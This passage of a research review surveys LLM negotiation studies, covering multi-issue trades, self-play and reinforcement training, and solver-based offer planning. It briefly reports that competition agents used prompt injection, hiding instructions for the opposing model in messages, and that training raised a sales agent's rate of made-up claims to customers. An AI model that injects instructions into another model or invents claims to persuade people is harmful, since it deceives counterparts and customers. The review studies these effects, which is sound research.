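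The two models that improved their offers most also reasoned at much greater length. GPT-5 generated about 1,800 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning per message and GPT-5-mini about 1,500, compared with about 60 for the two versions of GPT-5.1 and none for GPT-4.1. Longer reasoning may help a model find trades, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 give this less support, since its last offers were worth about the same with medium reasoning as with the highest setting. Other differences between the GPT models may also explain why some improved their offers more.

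The rules allowed offers that left issues blank, and some of the averages include them. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's first offers averaged 10,316 points, less than the worst complete contract. Blank issues could have lowered other averages too, so the table shows only roughly how well each model traded. GPT-5.1's first offers varied little, which suggests that few had blanks.

Most of these negotiations failed. The program deducted time for each message as if someone were speaking it at 150 words per minute, and the deadlines were four, five and six minutes. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when given only the total time, and in 32% when given the time remaining with each message. GPT-4.1 had the highest rates, at 45% and 72%. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 98% to 100% of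 negotiations. Its failures under time limits therefore had more to do with timing than with finding acceptable terms.

Updates on the remaining time had almost no effect on GPT-5.1-chat-latest's offers. Its final offers were worth 19,454 points with updates and 19,476 without. It made more deals with updates because it accepted more offers of the same kind.

Each side could take another offer worth 4,500 points instead of agreeing, for a combined 9,000. That is over 11,000 points less than the pair would get from the middle-option contract, a loss more than three times as large as the loss from missing every trade.

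Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline, so we can't tell whether people would have traded better under these deadlines. New Recruit is widely used in teaching, so a model may have read about the exercise and known where the trades were, which would make the middling offers more surprising. The researchers repeated the deadline test with GPT-5.1-chat-latest on a second, eight-issue exercise, but at most 5% of those negotiations ended in a deal.

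### Contracts with more than a price

The newest models in these studies were tested in AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated markets for shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B. Each model played both buyers and sellers. The three commercial models date from February and March 2026, so the results may not hold for models released since.

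Unlike the scored part of CraigslistBargain, AgenticPay gives both sides values for terms other than the price, such as delivery speed, return policy or the length of a lease. In simplified notation, the two sides' scores for a contract are

buyer's score = V − p + Σₖ bₖ

seller's score = p − C + Σₖ sₖ

where V is what the product is worth to the buyer, C is the seller's cost, p is the price, and bₖ and sₖ are what the chosen option for term k is worth to each side. Adding the two cancels the price and leaves V − C + Σₖ (bₖ + sₖ). The pair can raise this total only through the other terms, so the score does register cross-issue trades.

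Suppose a product is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $70. Fast delivery is worth another $12 to the buyer and costs the seller another $4. A sale with slow delivery gives them a combined gain of $30, and one with fast delivery gives them $38. If they add fast delivery and raise the price by $8, each gains $4 more.

When one buyer deals with one seller, a contract is Pareto-optimal only if it yields the largest possible total, because they can divide any extra value through the price. This wasn't true in Deal or No Deal. Liu and colleagues counted contracts within about 5% of the largest possible total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached this level most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4.

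Because of this difference in definition, those rates aren't comparable with the higher figure of 76.9% for people in Deal or No Deal. AgenticPay also has no human baseline, and people might miss many of the same trades.

Reaching agreement was much easier, and few negotiations ran out of time. The average negotiation lasted between three and seven rounds. In the second column of results, failed negotiations score zero, as do contracts that left either side worse off than no deal.

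| Model | Ran out of time | Share of the largest possible total, failures and invalid contracts as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 35% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 29% |

Among agreed contracts alone, the average ranged from 57% of the possible total for InternVL3-38B to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Liu and colleagues describe the remaining 33% to 43% as value the agents failed to capture, but missed trades may account for only part of it. Three-quarters of the tasks had several buyers, several sellers or both, and the maximum was based on the best possible pairing, so a buyer who chose the wrong seller would fall short even with perfect terms. Poor pairing can't be the main cause, at least for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, because it captured only 58% of the possible total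 when one buyer faced one seller, compared with 52% in the larger markets, counting failures and invalid contracts as zero.

The average also doesn't show how much of the gain from trading across issues the models captured, because part of the total comes from making the sale at all. In the example with fast delivery, a pair that misses the only available trade still gets $30 out of $38, or 79%. Another pair might lose the same share through several bad choices of terms. It would help to know what the models would have scored with terms chosen at random.

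AgenticPay's headline measure, GlobalScore, is less useful for this question because it also rewards speed and an equal split. It multiplies the two sides' shares of the possible total, so a contract that reaches the maximum but splits it 90 to 10 gets the same credit for quality as one that reaches 60% of the maximum and splits it equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest GlobalScore, 42.3 out of 100.

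### Agreeing to less than no deal

The AgenticPay averages also suggest that models sometimes disregarded their own values. GPT-5.4 ran out of time in only 3.1% of negotiations. Even if its contracts had been as poor as the weakest model's, it would have averaged about 55% of the possible total. It averaged 41%, so some of its contracts must have left the buyer or the seller worse off than no deal.

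Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of mistake directly in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five parties negotiate a project with five issues, and a proposal passes if four of them accept it. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total below which it would do better without a deal. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. The table shows the results before the researchers added any system for tracking trust.

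| Model | Reached agreement | Agreements that included an acceptance below a party's own minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |

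To avoid this mistake, a model only has to add up five of its own scores and compare the sum with its minimum. Reasoning almost eliminated the errors in most cases, which fits what Kwon and colleagues saw when they asked GPT-4 to work through the arithmetic. But even with reasoning, about one in seven of GPT-5.4-Mini's agreements was bad for a party that had accepted it. Some of the models with the most agreements had accepted deals they should have refused, so more agreements didn't necessarily mean better negotiating.

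Sarker and colleagues didn't design their test to detect trades across issues. A valid agreement may still leave out a trade that would have helped several parties, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash could have reached its many valid agreements without finding any such trades. The results do show that a model can fail before it reaches the harder problem of working out what others want. A model that can't tell whether a package is better for it than no deal has little chance of recognising what it could give up with little loss.

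### How much depends on the prompt

Different instructions may partly explain the difference between studies. In AgenticPay, each agent fills in a private note before every message, with spaces for the worst price the other side would accept, the other side's tactics and the agent's own plan. The note has no space for which terms the other side cares about most, which the agent needs to know to propose a trade. The buyer's instructions describe it as looking for a good deal, and the seller's instructions are to maximise profit while being reasonable.

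Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to negotiate but not to create value through trades. A prompt that directs attention to the price may have contributed to this, but removing the note lowered Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's GlobalScore from 30.9 to 27.4 in two-party talks and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. The researchers didn't report a version that asked for the other side's priorities.

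In the job-contract study, though, the prompt told the manager to concede on low-value items to win high-value ones, and told the candidate to look for trades that create value. Most models' last offers were still worth less than the middle-option contract. Evidently, telling a model to trade is not enough if it doesn't work out which issues to exchange.

People can also supply the strategy in a prompt. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), researchers ran an international competition in which participants wrote and repeatedly refined prompts for negotiating agents. The winning agent combined a traditional framework for preparing a negotiation with techniques specific to language models. The researchers concluded that established principles of human negotiation remain crucial when both sides are programs. They also found effective methods with no human counterpart, such as prompt injection,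 in which an agent hides instructions for the other model in its messages.

This result is weaker evidence of what the models do unaided, because the participants wrote their own knowledge of bargaining into the prompts. A model that trades well under such a prompt may be following a person's plan. An agent could also do well by using prompt injection to win concessions, without finding any trade that helps both sides.

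## 2023 to 2026: Negotiation training and offer planning for large language models

Prompting a language model to look for trades doesn't teach it to find them. Since 2023, researchers have tried training models on the results of the models' own negotiations and using a separate program to work out the offers. Training has mostly taught models to reach agreement or to claim a larger share. Joint points per deal also rose in a few cases, most clearly when models were rewarded for joint points or when a separate program computed the offers. Only one of the studies with several issues let people negotiate with the trained models.

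### Keeping the conversations that scored well

Liao and colleagues used a simpler form of self-play than the 2017 method. Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games of Deal or No Deal, which produced 1,000 records, two per game, one from each player's side. They kept the records of players who scored above average and trained the model to imitate them. The new model then played another 500 games, and the cycle ran for up to ten rounds. The main experiments used no human negotiations, and the model started with only the rules, the items and how much each item was worth to it.

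Each player's reward was its own points plus λ times its partner's. Setting λ = 0 gave the original game. With λ = 1, both players earned their combined points, and with λ = −1, each earned its own points minus its partner's. The starting model, items and training method stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward and the instructions describing it.

At first, the filter mainly selects for agreement. Untrained GPT-3.5 reached a deal with its copy in 6.8% of games and averaged 0.4 points in the original game, so a player who scored a single point was above average. The quality of the deal starts to matter once most games end in agreement. Suppose the average has reached 5.8 points and two players divide the three books, three hats and ball from the earlier example. The trade gives them 6 and 7 points, so the program keeps both records for the model to imitate. The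 near-even split gives them 5 and 6, and a lopsided deal might give them 9 and 1, so the program keeps only the higher scorer's record from each. If the reward is instead the two players' combined points and the average is 12, the program keeps both records of the trade, worth 13, and drops the other two deals, worth 11 and 10.

### What the change of reward did

When the model was rewarded for its own score, its average against a copy of itself rose from 0.4 to 5.8 points, or 11.6 for the pair. When it was rewarded for the pair's joint score, that score rose from 0.7 to 12.1. Both figures count failures as zero. The table shows how the games ended after ten rounds, with the last column calculated from the other two.

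| Reward | Partner | Agreed | Pareto-optimal, among all games | Pareto-optimal, among agreed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Copy | 96.4% | 46.0% | 48% |
| Own score | Person | 76.5% | 49.0% | 64% |
| Joint points | Copy | 91.0% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Joint points | Person | 64.0% | 38.0% | 59% |

In self-play, the joint reward doubled the share of agreed deals that were Pareto-optimal. Both models started as the same GPT-3.5, so habits inherited from human text can't explain the difference. Sharing information probably helped. Liao and colleagues often saw the models with the joint reward disclose to each other exactly what each item was worth to them, which carries no risk when both sides are rewarded for the same total.

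Even these models fell well short of the 15 joint points possible with perfect play. They averaged 12.1 joint points with 91% agreement, or about 13.3 points per deal, which is close to the average for Pareto-optimal outcomes (13.2). They had learned to avoid wasteful deals but did not reliably pick the best one.

Much of this skill disappeared when a person took the copy's place. The pair's average joint score rose from 4.6 points before training to a peak of 11.6, but declined before the tenth round. Some people didn't finish reading the model's long messages and then submitted a division that didn't match.

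The model trained on its own score improved from 0.8 points to 4.9 against people. Its scores against people rose over the rounds (r = 0.29), but the trend vanished when Liao and colleagues left out the failed games (r = −0.04), so the model had learned to complete negotiations but not to get better deals. In 2017 and 2018, training for the agent's own score had driven people away, but those agents had first learned from human transcripts and already reached agreement in most of their conversations, whereas GPT-3.5 could barely complete a game and agreed with people only 13.3% of the time before training.

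After ten rounds, GPT-3.5 performed much like the small imitation network of 2017. Their agreement rates with people were identical, and their Pareto rates differed by only about 2 percentage points, whether the partner was a person or a copy of the model. The workers, their pay and some of the rules differed, so the closeness is partly luck. Still, a model with no training on the 2017 transcripts can miss trades about as often as the 2017 network did. GPT-3.5 may have picked up human bargaining habits from its general training text, so this result doesn't entirely rule out that models inherit missed trades from people.

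The human transcripts also seem to have helped overall. After training on 300 human games and two rounds of self-play, GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 points against a copy of itself and 5.7 against people. When it started instead from games GPT-4 had played against itself, it scored 5.8 in both tests after two rounds, but a third round lowered its score against people to 3.6. A drop that large suggests that the human tests were noisy, so it is uncertain which starting point was better.

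Players had to submit the items they would receive, but the model trained with the fully competitive reward learned to submit the items its opponent should receive. When two copies do this, their submissions still add up to the whole pool, so the program records a valid deal. A person who follows the rules submits the same items as the model, so the entries conflict. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people failed. Liao and colleagues attribute the model's behavior to the small number of successful early games, which let an accidental habit take over. As in 2017, when the models' language drifted, the copies had settled on a convention that worked only between themselves, but here they still used English.

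### Computing the offer with a solver

Kwon and colleagues left the language model untrained and gave the choice of offers to a procedure called ASTRA. Their agent negotiates over the food, water and firewood of CaSiNo in these steps:

1. It asks about the partner's priorities early on and updates its estimate after each message. If the partner's offers contradict the estimate, it works the order out again.
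2. It judges whether the partner's latest offer is fair and whether the partner has become greedier or more generous.
3. It passes the estimated values to a solver, a program that finds the division with the highest value of a given formula. The solver runs many times with slightly different settings and returns a list of good offers.
4. A language model playing the partner rates how acceptable each offer is. The agent also rates how well each offer fits a negotiation tactic, then combines the ratings, picks an offer and writes the message.

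If the partner's answer about priorities is unclear, the agent assumes that the partner's priorities are the reverse of its own, which is the opposite of the fixed-pie bias. This assumption is right for only one of the six possible orders, but it makes the agent look for a trade from the start.

The solver maximises

S_agent + (1 − λ) · S_partner, subject to S_agent ≤ S_max

where the two scores are the points each side would get and S_max caps the agent's demand. Here λ is a measure of selfishness, unlike the λ in the self-play experiment. At λ = 1 the partner's points count for nothing, and at λ = 0 they count as much as the agent's own.

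Suppose the agent values each package of food at 5 points, water at 4 and firewood at 3, the partner's values are the reverse, and the cap is 27 points. The agent must give up at least 9 of the 36 points. It could give up exactly 9 by handing over either one food and one water package, worth 7 points to the partner, or all three firewood packages, worth 15. With λ = 1 the solver scores both offers equally, but with any lower value it chooses the firewood offer, which yields 42 joint points, the maximum. On average, the agent set λ to about 0.9 against greedy partners, 0.5 against neutral ones and 0.3 against generous ones, so the partner's points nearly always had some weight.

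Kwon and colleagues ran 100 simulated negotiations for each pairing, with GPT-4o as the partner. The joint totals are sums of their results.

| Agent | Partner's instructions | Walkaways | Agent's and partner's points per agreed deal | Joint points per agreed deal | Joint points, walkaways as 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 after imitation and self-play | Ordinary | 0% | 18.86 and 19.06 | 37.92 | 37.92 |
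| Agent without ASTRA | Ordinary | 4% | 20.75 and 16.83 | 37.58 | 36.48 |
| Agent with ASTRA | Ordinary | 16% | 24.31 and 14.50 | 38.81 | 34.20 |
| Agent with ASTRA | Be fair | 35% | 25.24 and 13.92 | 39.16 | 28.96 |
| Agent with ASTRA | Be greedy | 85% | 24.33 and 16.20 | 40.53 | 14.58 |

ASTRA added 1.2 joint points to the average deal with an ordinary partner, probably by finding trades that the agent would otherwise have missed. Twelve more negotiations ended in walkaways, which could have raised the average by removing the deals with least to gain, but this effect would have been small. If all 12 had been between pairs with identical priorities, whose deals always total 36, leaving them out would have raised the average only from 37.6 to 37.8.

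Per completed deal, the agent earned 3.6 points more and its partner 2.3 fewer. With walkaways included, the pair's total fell by 2.3 points. The agent initiated every walkaway, following a rule that ends the talks after three turns without a concession or after repeated bad offers. A more patient rule might have saved some of the lost deals.

The selection step also affects the joint total. In a separate test, the researchers had the agent ignore tactics and always send the offer that the simulated partner found most acceptable. Walkaways dropped to 3%, and the pair averaged 37.1 joint points with walkaways included, the highest of any weighting they tried. The pair averaged 35.3 at the weighting that was best for the agent itself.

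Six experts rated single offers on a four-point scale for how strategic they were. ASTRA's offers averaged 2.91, compared with 1.98 for those of the ordinary GPT-4o partner. No person bargained with ASTRA, and an offer that scores well on this scale can still make a person leave the negotiation.

### Training sellers on longer contracts

The most detailed evidence on training with many issues comes from Tabacof and Joglekar's *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026). They trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, as sellers. The contracts had seven to ten terms. Buyer and seller always wanted opposite things on some terms, such as price, and each had its own preferred option on the others. The importance of every term also differed between the two sides, which left room for trades.

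Each seller's reward was its own score, scaled so that its worst possible contract counted as 0 and its best as 1. Failing to reach a deal lowered the reward by 0.3, and badly formed messages and long negotiations lowered it slightly. The sellers trained against frozen copies of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers then tested them against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

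Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model at two learning rates, which set how far each update moves the model. They compared trained and untrained sellers only on scenarios where both closed a deal, so failed negotiations don't affect these figures. The table leaves out the smallest model.

| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's gain on opposed terms | Seller's gain on other terms | Buyer's change | Joint change |
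|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | Lower | +0.006 | +0.018 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion | Lower | +0.049 | +0.016 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | Lower | +0.062 | +0.016 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5 billion | Tripled | +0.037 | +0.051 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion | Tripled | +0.062 | +0.015 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Tripled | +0.065 | +0.015 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the lower rate, the two larger sellers took about nine-tenths of their gain from the buyer, and the change in joint value was too small to distinguish from zero. This is similar to the 2017 reinforcement learning result. At the tripled rate, they took only about half of their gain from the buyer, and joint value clearly rose. Both rates used the same reward and practice partners, so a selfish reward doesn't by itself determine how much of the gain comes at the partner's expense. It isn't clear why the higher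 rate helped. The researchers trained each seller only once, so another run might have come out differently.

The joint gains may not all come from trades, either. A term that nobody mentions adds nothing to either side's raw score, so a seller can create value by raising more terms. The largest seller at the tripled rate named terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0% before training, and covered about two-thirds of the contract at once. But the 4.5-billion-parameter model also raised joint value and opened this way in only 20.7% of negotiations, so a long opening list wasn't necessary. Tabacof and Joglekar did not calculate how many contracts were Pareto-optimal, which would have helped show whether the gains came from trades.

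Two other 2026 studies cover price alone, so they can't show trades across issues. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that a trained agent with 30 billion parameters earned more than twice the reward of much larger models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) is still useful here for its findings on imitation.

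Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. Imitation made them harder bargainers. When the smaller model was a buyer against GPT-4.1, its share of the available gain per deal rose from 22.4% to 40.8%, but it closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then lowered its share to 20.4% and restored agreement. In 2017, by contrast, imitation had produced soft bargainers and reinforcement learning had produced hard ones. The researchers attribute the drop in share to their reward, which gave no points for surplus either when the model sensibly walked away or when it accepted a loss, so it had little reason to hold out. The effect of imitation therefore depends partly on the bargaining in the transcripts.

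### Partners that learn, and doing without one

Models trained against a frozen partner still learn habits that fail with other partners. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3.5 models on Deal or No Deal, using each model's own score as the reward. After training against a frozen Qwen model, the 4-billion-parameter version reached agreement with that partner in 86.5% of games, but with two unfamiliar models in only 43.1% and 52.3%.

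To address this, they trained both sides. Each side has its own parameters and reward, and sometimes practises against an older version of the other so that it doesn't adapt only to the latest one. A penalty also keeps each model close to its starting point. These measures are meant to prevent the instability that occurred in 2017 and 2023 when the partner also changed during training. The table shows the results for the 9-billion-parameter models. The joint value covers only agreed deals.

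| Practice partner | Agreed with GLM-5.2 | Joint value | Agreed with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen | 79.4% | 0.741 | 59.6% | 0.750 |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.4% | 0.848 | 86.4% | 0.873 |
| Learning partner (first of the two agents) | 94.8% | 0.854 | 98.4% | 0.870 |

Practice against the learning partner led to more agreements than practice against DeepSeek, but the value of the deals was almost the same. If failures count as zero, the joint value against DeepSeek rises from about 0.75 to 0.86, entirely because more games end in a deal. The choice of frozen partner affected the value of the deals much more, since practice against the stronger DeepSeek added more than 0.1 to their joint value. Two untrained models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached a higher joint value of 0.943 when they played each other, though they agreed in only 84.4% of games.

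Unlike the agreement rates, these joint values don't fit well with the scores for each side, so they need some caution. Two copies of GLM-5.2 averaged 0.50 each and had a joint value of 0.947. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek averaged 0.73 and 0.74 against each other, yet their joint value was practically the same.

The agent trained against DeepSeek reached a deal with a copy of itself in only 46.2% of games. The selfish agents of 2023 had similarly deadlocked with their own copies. The agent trained with a partner that was also learning reached a deal in 71.9% of games. Wang and colleagues tested only against other models, so it is not yet known whether people would also walk away less often from the second agent.

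*Iterative Policy Optimization* first has the agent hold a batch of complete conversations, then updates it without a practice partner. A second model learns from the batch to predict how many points each message will eventually lead to, and this prediction becomes the message's reward. A question about priorities can therefore earn credit as soon as the agent asks it, if such questions led to good deals in the batch. The 2017 method gave such early messages little credit.

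The paper reports that the method outperformed other forms of training on six negotiation tasks against a fixed language model. In principle, the agent could learn from conversations with real customers, which would avoid the problem of the compliant simulated partner. But the training data would then include negotiations that customers walked away from, and someone would have to accept those failures while the agent learned.

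### Repetition, stray code and false statements

Large language models have kept to recognisable English during this training, even when Liao and colleagues used no human dialogues. But when GPT-3.5 was rewarded for its own score, its dialogues became shorter and its vocabulary shrank from round to round. When it was rewarded for joint points, its dialogues grew longer and its vocabulary held steady or expanded. Long arguments often ended without a deal, so filtering by the model's own score tended to discard them, while agents with a shared goal benefited from explaining what they wanted.

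Messages in the contract negotiations also became repetitive. Tabacof and Joglekar found that 30.3% of the messages from their largest seller model began with the same three words when it was trained at the tripled rate, compared with 14.4% at the lower rate. The smallest model's messages were worse after training at ten times the lower rate. In 91.6% of them, the text meant for the buyer contained fragments of the code that the program uses to record offers, and over half began with "I appreciate".

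That model's average score still rose, mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the practice partners. Joint value didn't change, because the buyers lost as much as the seller gained. Measuring how far training had moved each model from its starting point didn't reveal the damage. The largest seller had moved further and passed all four of the researchers' original checks, while the damaged model failed three.

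The evidence on honesty is mixed. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to flag messages that misstated an item's value, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted an agreement. Such messages fell from 27% to 6% when the reward was the model's own score, and from 24% to 4% when it was the two sides' combined points. In a check of 100 messages, GPT-4's judgments matched the researchers' 92% of the time. The count doesn't separate lies from confusion, so most of the improvement may be fewer mistakes. The count would also miss the feigned interest described in 2017, because an agent can ask for an item that is worthless to it without saying anything false about the item's value.

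Wang and colleagues saw the opposite trend in a second task, in which a model phones simulated customers and tries to get permission to contact them again. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training with a learning partner raised the success rate from 62.8% to 89.6%, but it also raised the rate of hallucinations (made-up information) from 2.5% to 8.5%. For the smaller model, the hallucination rate rose from 10.3% to 28.6%. In Deal or No Deal, a player who invents items can't submit a valid division, so the rules penalize at least that kind of error, whereas a salesperson's invented claim may help win the customer over.
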